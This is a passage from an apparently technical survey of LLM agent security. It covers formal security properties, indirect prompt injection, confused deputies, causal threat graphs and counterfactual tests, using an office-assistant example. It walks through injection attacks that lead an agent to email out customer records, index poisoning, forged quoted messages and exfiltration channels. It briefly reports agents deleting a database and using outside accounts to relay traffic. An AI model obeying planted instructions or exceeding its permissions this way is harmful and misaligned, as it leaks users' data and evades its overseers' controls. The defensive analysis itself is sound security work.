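A few months before the position paper, the same group published a formal definition of agent security in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026). It judges each action $a_t$ against an execution context:

$$C_t = (p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t, E_t, S_{\mathrm{auth},t}, G)$$

Here $p$ is the user's request, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the trajectory (the actions and observations so far), $M_t$ is the agent's memory, and $E_t$ is the state of the outside systems. $S_{\mathrm{auth},t}$ is the set of authenticated sources, such as logged-in users. $G$ is a permission graph, where an edge from one source to another means the first may access or influence the second.

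Deciding whether an action is secure requires information that nobody can simply look up. The framework assigns this work to five oracles, which are hypothetical functions that always return the right answer:

- $H_p(p)$ extracts the user's objective, $o_0$.
- $H_{\mathrm{Tr}}(\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0)$ is 1 if the steps so far serve that objective, and 0 otherwise.
- $H_a(a_t, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0)$ is 1 if the next action serves it, and 0 otherwise.
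- $I(a_t, f, M_t, p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1})$ finds the inputs that acted as instructions for the action, where $f$ is the language model.
- $L(x)$ gives the sources of an input $x$.

The four security properties follow from these. **Task alignment** requires that the objective belongs to a set $O$ of permitted objectives and that $H_{\mathrm{Tr}} = 1$. **Action alignment** requires $H_a = 1$. **Source authorization** requires that every input that acted as an instruction came from an authenticated source. **Data isolation** requires that $G$ permits every data flow from source to destination.

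All four must hold at every step, because a violation at one step corrupts the context for the next.

### The customer file, step by step

Suppose the office assistant is about to email the customer file to an outside address on both Monday and Tuesday. On Monday, an employee asked it to send the file to the company's auditor. On Tuesday, an employee asked it to summarize the morning's mail. The assistant has read the outsider's email, which contains an instruction to forward the file, and has opened the file.

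| Check before sending | Monday: the auditor | Tuesday: the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, $H_p$ | Deliver the file to the auditor | Summarize the mail |
| Do the steps so far serve it? $H_{\mathrm{Tr}}$ | Yes, the assistant opened the file and looked up the address | No, the summary didn't require the customer file |
| Does sending serve it? $H_a$ | Yes | No |
| What acted as an instruction? $I$ | The employee's request | The outsider's email |
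| Where did it come from? $L$ | A logged-in employee | An unauthenticated stranger |
| May the file go to this recipient? $G$ | Yes | No |

The assistant calls the same tool with the same attachment on both days, but Monday's email satisfies all four properties and Tuesday's violates all four. A check at every step would have stopped Tuesday's run earlier, when the assistant tried to open the file.

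Most attacks are less clear-cut. If the employee on Tuesday had asked the assistant to send a client's record to that client, and the outsider's email had supplied a false address for the client, the steps so far would look fine. The verdict would depend on whether the permission graph recorded which address belongs to the client.

### Defining indirect prompt injection

In the framework paper, Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as a violation of two properties at once. It occurs when some input $x$ that acted as an instruction has a source $s \in L(x)$ such that

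$$s \notin S_{\mathrm{auth},t} \quad \text{and} \quad H_a(a_t, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 0$$

An action results from an indirect injection when an unauthenticated source directed it and it fails to serve the user's objective. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, "bake at 350°F" comes from an unauthenticated source but serves the objective, so it isn't an injection. In a direct injection, the logged-in user gives the improper order. The order passes the source check but violates task alignment, because the user's objective conflicts with the developer's standing instructions.

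The definition is harder to apply when an employee tells the office assistant, "Do what the partner's email asks." Suppose the email asks for the renewal date of a contract and later for the whole customer file. If the employee's objective is to do whatever the email asks, then sending the file serves it, $H_a = 1$, and no injection has occurred. If the objective is to deal with the renewal, then $H_a = 0$ and the same action is an injection. The classification therefore depends on how $H_p$ interprets the employee's instruction. Data isolation can still stop the file from being sent if the permission graph doesn't let customer records go to the partner, although the event would then count as a leak and not as an injection.

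Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) note in *The Devil is in the Context* that a sentence such as "Send the completed report to the address below" is content when the user wants a summary and a command when the user asks the agent to carry out the document. They argue that even in the second case, the user's task and the system's policy limit the document's authority. This supports the narrow interpretation, but somebody still has to determine where the limit lies.

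In their later position paper, Siu and colleagues simplify the definition of indirect prompt injection to a violation of source authorization alone. This violation occurs when the agent acts on a command from a source that the deployer hasn't authorized to give commands. Under a strict reading, the assistant would commit a violation even by sending the renewal date, since the partner's email isn't an authorized source. Applying the simpler definition doesn't require deciding whether the action served the task, but it does require an account of when a user can delegate authority to a document.

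An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any command. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) describe a dispute over a damaged item in which the user tells the agent to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record authorizes $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the authorized total as $1,074.99. They count this as indirect prompt injection because the buyer has no authority to set the refund. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave, a false reason would be ordinary misinformation.

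Such claims are hard for existing defences to catch. Zhang and colleagues tested five models on 90 cases of this kind. Under a defence that detects and removes injections, attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue succeeded 2.4% of the time, but attacks that misstated the current facts succeeded 12.1% of the time. A defence that restricts tool calls by policy lowered the success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%. The agent was supposed to issue a refund anyway, so only the amount was wrong.

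### The confused deputy

Tuesday's attack uses the assistant's permission to open the customer file, which makes the assistant a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write to its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. The company kept its billing file in the same directory. A user asked the compiler for debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing information.

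*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the pattern to four conditions. Let $U$ be whoever makes the request, $D$ the deputy, and $(o, r)$ a right $r$ over an object $o$, such as the right to read the customer file. A confused deputy occurs when

1. $U$ doesn't hold $(o, r)$,
2. $D$ does hold $(o, r)$,
3. $U$ sends $D$ a request, and
4. $D$ exercises $(o, r)$ as a consequence.

The outsider's email meets all four conditions, and so does a logged-in employee's request to see everyone's salaries if the assistant can open the salary database and the employee can't. In the framework paper, Siu and colleagues reserve the term for cases like the employee's, while the position paper also applies it to indirect injection. A defence that only checks who is logged in stops the outsider but not the employee. Siu and colleagues classify the salary case as a failure of source authorization, but the employee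 is authenticated and passes that check. Data isolation blocks the query because the permission graph has no edge between the employee and the database.

An agent is easier to confuse than Tymshare's compiler, which received the file name in a slot meant for file names. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent needs permission to use its tools, and that those tools are also sources of untrusted text. Text that arrives as data from one tool can therefore direct another tool with the user's authority.

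*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* audits the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether a particular call, with its amount or recipient, is authorized. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default software carried out a request to redirect payouts to an attacker's account. A separate program with a fixed list of approved accounts blocked the same request.

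Hardy argued that the compiler acted for both the user and the company but couldn't indicate whose authority it was using for which file. He proposed replacing file names with references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. He called these references capabilities, a different sense of the word from an attacker's capabilities. The user could have given the compiler such a reference to the billing file only if the user already had access to that file.

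The equivalent for the office assistant would be to grant access separately for each task. When an employee asks it to write to a client about a renewal, the software would give it only that client's record and address. The outsider could still ask by email for the whole customer file, but the assistant couldn't open it. But something has to work out from the employee's request which records to hand over, and this again requires $H_p$.

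### Does a defence need all four properties?

In Siu and colleagues' main example, the same command to delete a file comes from either the file's owner or a malicious document. Checking the source is enough to separate the attack from the legitimate use, so they overstate the problem when they claim that a defence that doesn't verify all four properties is "structurally incapable" of doing so.

A weaker claim, that an attack can violate any one of the properties without violating the others, is more plausible. An authenticated researcher who asks for help weaponizing anthrax violates only task alignment. An agent that deletes a production database to free up storage violates only action alignment. An assistant that mentions one customer's balance to another customer violates only data isolation. Siu and colleagues give an example for source authorization, in which a cooking assistant orders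 ingredients and follows a recipe website's instruction to "use payment method ending in 9876". The purchase serves the task, but the website isn't authorized to choose the card.

However, their own formula doesn't catch the payment example. To allow for recipes, it accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the user's objective. Write $T$, $A$ and $D$ for task alignment, action alignment and data isolation, and $S$ for the statement that every instruction came from an authenticated source. The formula then has the form

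$$\text{secure} \iff T \land A \land (S \lor A) \land D$$

$S \lor A$ is true whenever $A$ is true, so the formula reduces to $T \land A \land D$ and the source check never changes the verdict. Siu and colleagues say that both forms of alignment hold in the payment example, so the formula approves the purchase unless data isolation prevents it.

The position paper avoids this problem by treating source authorization as a separate requirement. It also measures action alignment against the objective the agent is currently pursuing, even a hijacked one, while task alignment covers whether that objective was authorized. These changes allow each property to fail separately, but they also cause the strictness about delegated documents described above.

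Checking one property can still stop many attacks. Siu and colleagues regard a filter that limits the agent to the tools its task requires as an approximation of $H_a$. On AgentDojo, this filter cut the attack success rate by 88%. A detector cut it by 86%, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. Defences that only mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request cut the attack success rate by at most 28%. These figures come from one benchmark, and adaptive attackers later broke every detector that Nasr and colleagues tried.

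The four properties don't cover everything either. Siu and colleagues matched 87 papers on attacks and defences to them but say they can't prove the list is complete. Their framework leaves out availability, so it doesn't cover an email that sends the office assistant into an expensive loop (goal G4). Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. An agent might copy a sensitive file into a shared folder and later, for an unrelated reason, make that folder readable by everyone. Each action serves its task, but together they expose the file.

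### What if nobody can compute the oracles?

Exact oracles don't exist. Finding which inputs caused a model's action is an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Another language model currently judges whether an action serves an objective, and an attacker may fool that model too.

Siu and colleagues respond that the oracles are specifications, like the ideal functionalities that cryptographers use to state what a protocol should achieve. The comparison is helpful, but cryptographers also prove that a real protocol behaves almost exactly like the ideal one, while Siu and colleagues do not say how accurate the approximations must be.

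Even a low error rate per check can produce false alarms in many harmless tasks. Suppose a company checks all four properties at every step, each check raises a false alarm 1% of the time, and the errors are independent. A harmless 20-step task then has a $0.99^{80} \approx 0.45$ probability of finishing without a false alarm. In the position paper, Siu and colleagues suggest that operators can flag violations without blocking them and focus on the properties that matter most to them. This makes the errors less disruptive but doesn't reduce their number.

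Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments suggest how often a model errs when it makes these judgments itself. When a user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply to about half of the emails. A version of it trained to resist prompt injection did so more than 85% of the time. In another test, an attacking model got an assistant to send unauthorized email in 96.7% of cases, using tricks such as forging an earlier message from the user inside a quoted email thread. A program outside the model that recorded how each piece of text arrived would have distinguished the forgery from the user's own request. Ordinary software can therefore provide part of source attribution, even if it cannot provide the other oracles.

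The user's objective may also depend on more than the current request. When models could see earlier examples of legitimate requests, they carried out fewer requests that went beyond what the user had delegated. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 29.9% to 7.0%. But $H_p$ takes only the current request as input, so it can't use those examples.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a limit that better judgment can't overcome. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it, and the agent can't check whether this is true. Because the agent sees the same thing either way, it must pay with the same probability $q$ whether the claim is true or false. It therefore falls for an attack with probability $q$ and blocks a legitimate refund with probability $1 - q$, and no policy can make both probabilities small.

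Perfect oracles wouldn't help in this case, because none of the five takes the true state of the world, $E_t$, as an input, even though the execution context includes it. The solution is to verify the claim, for instance by asking the department head. The proof doesn't show that uncheckable claims will always exist, and a company can reduce their number by deciding which claims its assistant may act on without confirmation.

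### Starting from assets or from attacks

The contextual framework judges single actions, but an analyst also needs to find the threats to a whole system. Analysts commonly start with a known attack on AI systems from a catalogue such as MITRE's ATLAS and trace each of its steps through the product. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) object that this scales poorly, because every new attack requires a new analysis and the analyst has to see inside components that the company may have bought from someone else.

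One approach starts from assets and identifies eight types: inputs, outputs, details or explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the criteria for validation or monitoring, and the results of validation or monitoring. It also refines the classical security properties into nine things an attacker might be able to do to an asset. Four concern reading, from inspecting the whole asset to observing how often the system uses it. Four concern writing, and the ninth is withholding the asset.

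The most important of these for agents is "contribute", the ability to add to an asset without being able to read it. The outsider can write anything in an email, which is one component of the model's input. They can only contribute to the input as a whole, since they can't see the employee's request or the other mail. This limited ability is enough for prompt injection. The partner firm can also contribute to the dataset that the office assistant searches.

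The analysis then proceeds in three steps:

1. For each asset, the analyst records what attackers could do to it, based on known vulnerabilities in the company's own software and documented assumptions about components from elsewhere.
2. The analyst breaks each known attack down into the minimum abilities it requires. Planting a backdoor in an image classifier, for example, requires contributing to the training data and making limited changes to the images it later sees.
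3. A program compares the two lists and reports every attack whose requirements are all met.

When a new attack appears, the analyst repeats only the second step and the comparison. Hardware specialists can also contribute without knowing much about AI, because they only need to report that a fault lets someone alter the model's weights.

The eight types mostly describe parts of an AI system rather than what its owner would lose. The customer file counts only as part of a dataset, and credentials don't appear. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues add credentials, file access and the command line to the list when they analyse a programming assistant. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's four assets fill this gap. An analyst can start with what the company must not lose, then use the eight types to find the components that could endanger it.

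The comparison also can't find an attack that isn't in the catalogue. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues therefore recommend combining their method with analyses that start from attacks. The program also doesn't account for the order of events, because it checks each requirement separately. For example, it could report an attack on the office assistant that needs a poisoned document in the index before an employee searches, even if the company blocks all uploads until the search is over.

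## What a causal threat graph is and how to draw one

A causal threat graph shows the order in which the steps of an attack must happen and how each step makes the next one possible.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun define the graph as directed and acyclic, meaning that every connection has a direction and no route leads back to its starting point. It has five parts:

- A **node** is a stage in the agent's work or a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls this web page".
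- An **edge** is an arrow from one node to another. It stands for causal influence, meaning that the compromise of one element leads to the compromise of the next.
- A **technique label** on an edge names what the attacker does at that step.
- A **precondition** is a fact that must hold before the attacker can use the edge.
- A **defence point** is an edge that a filter, a validation step or some other control could block.

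In one example, an attacker controls a web page. An edge labelled "indirect prompt injection" leads from the page to a malicious command issued by the model, and an edge labelled "tool execution" leads from that command to a modified system file. The analyst marks defence points on the graph but keeps the edges, because a defence can fail.

A causal threat graph cannot contain loops, but an agent's results return to its context at every step. An analyst can avoid a loop by drawing a separate copy of the context for each step, so that every arrow points forward in time.

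### Five reference paths

Attackers usually combine several weaknesses. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe five attack routes that they think cover most of the exploits seen so far. The right-hand column shows how each route applies to the office assistant.

| Path | Route | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Direct prompt → tool misuse | A thief with an employee's password tells the assistant to delete shared files |
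| P2 | Outside content → model → tool | A stranger's email makes the assistant send out customer records |
| P3 | One tool → another tool | The assistant emails an employee to ask for a password, then uses it to open a protected document |
| P4 | Poisoned index → query → response | The partner's document contains a false price, and the assistant quotes it |
| P5 | One agent → another agent | A compromised scheduling agent sends the assistant a forged task |

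The preconditions differ a good deal. P2 requires little more than a place to put text that the agent will read. P4 requires some way to change the document collection, and P5 is easiest where agents accept messages without checking who sent them.

Some of these attacks are also hard to notice while under way. In P2, the planted text can sit unread for hours or days. In P3, each step may look harmless by itself, as when one tool writes a file that another tool reads later.

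An attack can move from one path to another. P4 normally ends with a false answer or a leak, but if the retrieved text contains instructions and the model follows them, the attack continues to an unauthorized action, much as in P2. An attack on the office assistant through the partner's document could follow this combined path.

### Drawing the office assistant's graph

Suppose the company most fears that customer records will reach an attacker by email. The easiest way to draw the graph is to start from that harm and work backwards, asking at each point what must have happened just before.

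An email with the records leaves the company (SENT) only if a program that checks outgoing mail accepts it (BROKER). The program can accept only an email the model proposed (CALL), and the proposal depends on the text the model read (CONTEXT). A malicious instruction can enter that text from a stranger's email (MAIL), or from the partner's document (DOC) through the search index (INDEX). The records come from the customer file (FILE).

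```
MAIL ------------+
                 |
DOC --> INDEX ---+--> CONTEXT --> CALL --> BROKER --> SENT
                 |
FILE ------------+
```

It helps to read each node as a true-or-false statement. BROKER, for example, means "the check has accepted the harmful email". If it only meant "there is a check", the edge from CALL to BROKER would be useless, because every proposed email reaches the check, including those it rejects.

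The analyst then labels the edges.

| Edge | Technique | Precondition | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL→CONTEXT | Indirect prompt injection | An employee's request leads the assistant to read the email | Keep strangers' mail out of tasks that use customer data |
| DOC→INDEX | Index poisoning | The partner can upload without review | Review uploads |
| INDEX→CONTEXT | Retrieval of the planted passage | The passage closely matches an employee's search | Search only reviewed documents |
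| FILE→CONTEXT | Misuse of the assistant's access | The assistant can open the file, and does | Release only the records the task needs |
| CONTEXT→CALL | Planted text directs the model | The assistant has a tool for sending email | Train the model to resist planted instructions |
| CALL→BROKER | An email that passes the check | The rules allow this content and recipient | Reject customer records addressed to unapproved recipients |
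| BROKER→SENT | None; this is ordinary sending | The mail program accepts the assistant's token | Hold the email until a person approves it |

FILE differs from the other starting points because the attacker doesn't control it. The file may be in the context because the employee's task needs it, or because the assistant followed the planted instruction to open it. In the second case the attack passes through the context twice, once to open the file and once to propose the email, so an exact drawing would have two copies of CONTEXT.

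After working backwards from the leak, the analyst should also work forwards from everything the attacker can write to. Once a planted instruction is in CONTEXT, it could also reach the assistant's notes or its answers to employees. These edges lead to other harms that the analyst would miss by only working backwards.

Each edge needs evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) grades the evidence for each edge separately, distinguishing controlled experiments from confirmed incidents. A path is credible if researchers have demonstrated every edge in some experiment, but that doesn't show that an attacker can follow it from end to end, because a step that worked on one system may fail on another.

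### AND and OR conditions

Three arrows lead into CONTEXT, but they don't all play the same role. Either the email or the poisoned index can supply the malicious instruction, so those two are alternatives. The customer file is necessary in both cases. If every edge's precondition holds, then

$$\text{CONTEXT} = (\text{MAIL} \lor \text{INDEX}) \land \text{FILE}$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". Here CONTEXT is true when the model's context contains both a malicious instruction and the customer records.

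Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) illustrates the same distinction with a burglar who wants to open a safe. Picking the lock and cutting the safe open are alternatives. But to learn the combination by eavesdropping, the burglar must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

Plain arrows don't show which conditions are alternatives and which must hold together. A program that only searched for a route from MAIL to SENT would report a possible leak even if the assistant had no access to the customer file. An analyst can prevent this by making file access a precondition on a later edge, or by using a hyperedge, an arrow that can start from several nodes at once. *SPEAR* (2025), which models attacks on computer networks, uses hyperedges because several nodes may set the preconditions of one attack. Logical rules can express the same thing and also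 let software generate the graph. In one *ATAG* rule, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection only if it takes outside input, runs on a susceptible model and lacks an input filter.

The formula also depends on the harm. The poisoned index may be enough to make the assistant misquote a price, and the customer file doesn't matter for that harm.

Matsuoka gives a general condition for leaks from agents. A leak requires

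$$S \land T \land A \land E \land R$$

The letters stand for the following:

- $S$, secret access: the agent can get at the secret, in this case the customer file.
- $T$, trigger: something activates the harmful behaviour. Matsuoka mainly has dormant backdoors in mind, but a planted email can play the same part.
- $A$, authority: the agent can propose or carry out the necessary action, such as sending an email.
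- $E$, exit channel: the system allows some route out.
- $R$, receiver: the attacker can receive the message and decode it.

Making any one of the five false prevents the leak. This can take more work than the formula suggests, because one letter may cover several alternatives. Matsuoka's list of exit channels includes email, web requests, lookups of server names, images that load from a remote address, and ordinary prose with a secret encoded in it. The exit condition for the office assistant might therefore be

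$$E = E_{\text{email}} \lor E_{\text{web}} \lor E_{\text{image}} \lor \dots$$

and it is false only if every term is false. A perfect check on outgoing email wouldn't have stopped the attack on Copilot, in which the data left through an image link. The office assistant's graph covers only email, so a company that wanted to rule out leaks altogether would have to add the other exits.

The receiver has no node in that graph either. SENT is true even if the attacker's mailbox is full and the message bounces. Leaving the receiver out is reasonable because the company can do little to stop an attacker from opening a mailbox.

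Matsuoka warns against reading such formulas as products of probabilities. Published success rates for the separate steps use incompatible scales and environments, so multiplying them would give a meaningless number.

### How it differs from other diagrams

**Attack trees** start with the attacker's goal at the root and break it into subgoals joined by AND or OR. Schneier assigns a cost to each of the smallest steps. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND node costs as much as all its children combined. In his example of a burglar opening a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the burglar can hire thugs to threaten that person instead.

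Each goal needs its own attack tree, whereas a causal threat graph can include CONTEXT once, with arrows to a leak, a false price and a poisoned note. The arrows also follow the order of the steps, while an AND node only means that all its children are necessary. The difference is small for a single harm, and an analyst could rewrite the office assistant's graph as a tree with SENT at the root.

**State-based attack graphs** record much more at each node. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* traces attack graphs to the 1990s. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) presents an early version, in which a node describes the machines the attacker has reached, the level of access gained and the changes made so far. An edge is a single action by the attacker or by an "unwitting assistant", such as a user who runs a malicious program. An AI agent that obeys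 a planted email would fit the description of an unwitting assistant well.

In 2002, Sheyner, Haines, Jha, Lippmann and Wing published a formal definition, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. An attack graph is a tuple

$$G = (S, \tau, S_0, S_s)$$

where $S$ is a set of states, $\tau$ contains the possible transitions between them, $S_0$ contains the initial states, and $S_s$ contains the states in which the intruder has succeeded. An attack is a sequence of transitions from an initial state to a success state. Each transition has preconditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards.

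A state here describes the whole system. The office assistant's graph has eight nodes, each true or false, so a state-based version could have up to $2^8 = 256$ states. It would also have separate routes for the email arriving before and after the assistant opens the file. IGI Global's *What is Attack Graphs* describes a more compact alternative, in which each node is a single precondition or effect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's graph is closer to the compact version.

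**Kill chains** divide an attack into ordered phases. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, list seven: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. They argue that one mitigation is enough to break the chain. That is true of a single chain, but a company that blocks the stranger's email can still be attacked through the partner's document.

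*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) adapts the kill chain to attacks on applications built on language models. Its seven stages are initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on the objective. The paper acknowledges that some attacks won't fit. A single email that makes the office assistant send out a file needs no persistence, command channel or lateral movement. Kill chains are useful for comparing attacks on different systems, but they don't show which steps are possible on a particular system.

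**Data-flow diagrams** show how data moves among people, programs and stores when a system works normally. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's diagram of a typical agent, which marks trust boundaries and ten attack surfaces, serves much the same purpose. These diagrams are a good source of candidate edges, but an analyst still has to work out which flows an attacker could exploit. For example, if the assistant writes to a log that no person or program acts on, that flow leads to no further compromise.

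**Provenance graphs** record what happened in a run. According to *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026), the nodes are normally processes, files and network endpoints, and the edges are time-ordered interactions between them. An investigator can trace damage back through the graph. These graphs omit much of what matters in an agentic system, such as messages between agents and the tasks they delegate, so the paper adds nodes and edges for them.

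In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), the nodes are the user's prompt and the agent's tool calls, and an edge shows where a value in a call came from. If the office assistant copied a recipient's address from a stranger's email, an edge labelled "recipient" would lead from the call that read the email to the call that sent the file. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that provenance should also help show whether a call was justified and whether the agent used its result appropriately.

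A threat graph, by contrast, includes attacks that nobody has tried yet. The two can be useful together, because a real incident may reveal an edge that the analyst left out.

### In what sense is the graph causal?

An arrow between two events can mean several things. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) builds two graphs from the record of an agent's run. In the first, an arrow means only that one event came directly after another. The second adds arrows where information could have passed between events, such as when the agent writes to its stored state and later reads the same entry, or when one tool returns a contact record and a later call uses that record's identifier.

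Even then, the information may not have made any difference. The office assistant might read a stranger's email, ignore it, and send a message it would have sent anyway.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's structural causal models give "making a difference" an exact meaning. Each variable has an equation,

$$x_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, u_i)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ are the variables with arrows into $x_i$, and $u_i$ stands for influences from outside the model. An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the equation for $X$ with the fixed value $x$ and leaves every other equation unchanged. $X$ has a causal effect on $Y$ if setting $X$ to different values in this way changes $Y$ or its probability.

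This differs from observing that two things occur together. The company's logs might show that the assistant sends more email on days when it reads more email. Both could rise only because those days are busy, in which case hiding some incoming mail from the assistant wouldn't reduce how much it sends.

The office assistant's graph becomes a structural causal model once it has equations. Number the edges $e_1$ to $e_7$ in the order of the table above, and let each be 1 if the step would succeed and 0 if it would fail. Then

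$$\begin{aligned}
\text{INDEX} &= e_2 \land \text{DOC} \\
\text{CONTEXT} &= \big((e_1 \land \text{MAIL}) \lor (e_3 \land \text{INDEX})\big) \land (e_4 \land \text{FILE}) \\
\text{CALL} &= e_5 \land \text{CONTEXT} \\
\text{BROKER} &= e_6 \land \text{CALL} \\
\text{SENT} &= e_7 \land \text{BROKER}
\end{aligned}$$

A defence is then an intervention on an edge. If the company keeps strangers' mail out of the model's context, it sets $e_1 = 0$, but SENT can still be true because the partner's document provides another route. If the check on outgoing mail reliably rejects customer records, then $e_6 = 0$ and SENT is false whatever the values of MAIL and DOC.

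Intervening on an edge is more precise than intervening on a node. Setting MAIL to 0 means deleting the email, so employees couldn't read it either. Setting $e_1$ to 0 leaves the email in the inbox but keeps it from reaching the assistant.

Many defences don't cut an edge completely. A filter that catches most planted emails makes $e_1 = 1$ less likely, and better training of the AI model makes $e_5 = 1$ less likely. The causal model needs probabilities as well as logic to represent these defences.

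Dehghantanha and Homayoun supply no structural equations. Their edges show that one thing influences another, but not how strongly or how several influences combine. That omission matters even in a small graph. In the earlier renewal example, the partner's document contained an instruction for the assistant to use the address in the latest email, and the outsider's email contained a false address. That attack needs both texts, so a structural equation would join MAIL and INDEX with AND. The arrows stay the same, but blocking either text is now enough to stop the attack.

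"Causal" is still a fair description, because an edge implies a prediction about what would happen if someone blocked it. But the graph alone gives no evidence that the prediction is correct.

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a design for investigating harm caused by groups of agents, apply interventions to recorded runs. They measure the effect of an event $X$ on a harm $\varphi$ as

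$$v(X) = P(\varphi) - P(\varphi \mid do(X \leftarrow \bot))$$

where $do(X \leftarrow \bot)$ means replaying the run with $X$ removed. If the office assistant leaked the file in the original run but almost never does so in replays without the stranger's email, $v(X)$ is close to 1. Sardianos and colleagues also use similarities between texts and measures of the model's attention, but only to decide which events to test. They give no causal weight to an agent's own explanation of its behaviour.

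### Routes that nobody drew

An arrow may be missing from a threat graph only because nobody thought of it, whereas a missing arrow in one of Pearl's causal diagrams is a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another.

Suppose the check on outgoing mail works perfectly, so $e_6 = 0$. The assistant, still following a planted instruction, saves the customer records in its notes. The designers forgot that the partner firm can read the folder containing those notes. The equations correctly give SENT = 0, but the records have left the company by a route that has no variable in the model.

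An agent may also create a connection that didn't exist when the analyst drew the graph, for example by opening an account on an outside service. Matsuoka notes that in the break-in at Hugging Face, the agents from OpenAI's evaluation used outside accounts to relay traffic and store data.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's definition doesn't handle this well. When they use the graph to calculate privilege-escalation distance, they describe its edges as "allowed influences" and treat the graph as fixed for each deployment. Such a graph can't include routes that nobody allowed or routes that the agent builds while running.

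State-based graphs offer a partial solution. Phillips and Swiler let each node overwrite the system's original configuration, so if an attacker changes a file's permissions, later steps use the new permissions. They also build attacks from small, generic actions, which can combine into new sequences. Sheyner and colleagues prove that their graphs are exhaustive, meaning they contain every attack possible in the model, but their example model has only four basic actions. If an attacker could take a fifth action that the model left out, the proof would still hold, but the graph would miss the attacks that use that action.

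An analyst can similarly draw every edge that the office assistant's permissions allow, including those the designers never intended anyone to use. CONTEXT would then have an arrow to every tool, and each tool would have an arrow to everything it can change, so the graph would show the shared notes folder. It would also contain many edges that no attacker ever uses, and it could still miss a route that depends on an unknown software flaw.

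The agent can also respond to the defence. Pearl's interventions leave all the other equations unchanged, but when the check rejects an email, the refusal normally returns to the assistant's context as an error message. The assistant may then try another tool, much as Schneier's burglar turns from bribes to threats, so blocking one edge can make another more likely to matter. Representing this requires an arrow from the refusal to the next copy of CONTEXT. The replays that Sardianos and colleagues propose allow for such responses, because the other agents can still act differently after the investigator removes an event.

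Matsuoka's conclusions assume that there are no unmodelled ways around the controls, and the paper proposes testing that assumption. Testers would make one barrier absolute, for instance by removing all outgoing connections, and see whether an adaptive model could recover the lost ability by combining its remaining tools. If the office assistant still got the records out, the company would need to add the missing edge to its graph.

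## Testing whether one step really causes the next

An edge in a threat graph means that blocking one step would make the next less likely. An engineer can test this by rerunning the agent with the first step blocked. Suppose the office assistant reads the morning's mail and proposes to send the customer file to an outside address. The engineer removes the stranger's email, reruns the assistant from the same point, and checks whether it still proposes to send the file.

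### Comparing two probabilities

Let $C$ be everything the model reads before it acts, $X$ the suspect part of it, and $a$ the action in question. The effect of $X$ on $a$ is

$$\delta_X(a) = P(a \mid C) - P(a \mid C \setminus X)$$

where $C \setminus X$ is the same context without $X$. This is the comparison that Sardianos and colleagues make for a recorded harm, applied to a single decision.

The engineer can remove the suspect text, mask it or replace it. Removing a whole email also removes any facts the task needs, so the action may change only because the assistant no longer knows a client's address. Masking hides just the suspicious passage. Replacing the text means rewriting it so that it keeps the facts but no longer works as a command.

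Everything else should stay the same. The second run should reuse the earlier actions and tool results, because two runs that start from the beginning can differ for unrelated reasons. The software should also record any proposed tool calls without carrying them out, or the test might send the file.

A single pair of runs is weak evidence because a model's output is partly random. Suppose the assistant would send the file 60% of the time with the email present and 10% of the time without it, so $\delta_X(a) = 0.5$. One run of each kind shows the expected change with probability $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, no change with probability 0.42, and the opposite change with probability 0.04. The standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.26 with five runs of each kind and about 0.08 with fifty.

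Results can vary between runs even with random sampling turned off. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saw this in *AttriGuard* after setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and fixing the random seeds. They suspect that providers send identical requests to differently configured machines, and they repeated their main experiments five times.

A positive result shows that this text changed this model's action in this context. A negative result isn't enough reason to delete the edge, because the attacker could word the next email differently.

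### CausalArmor: comparing the user with everyone else

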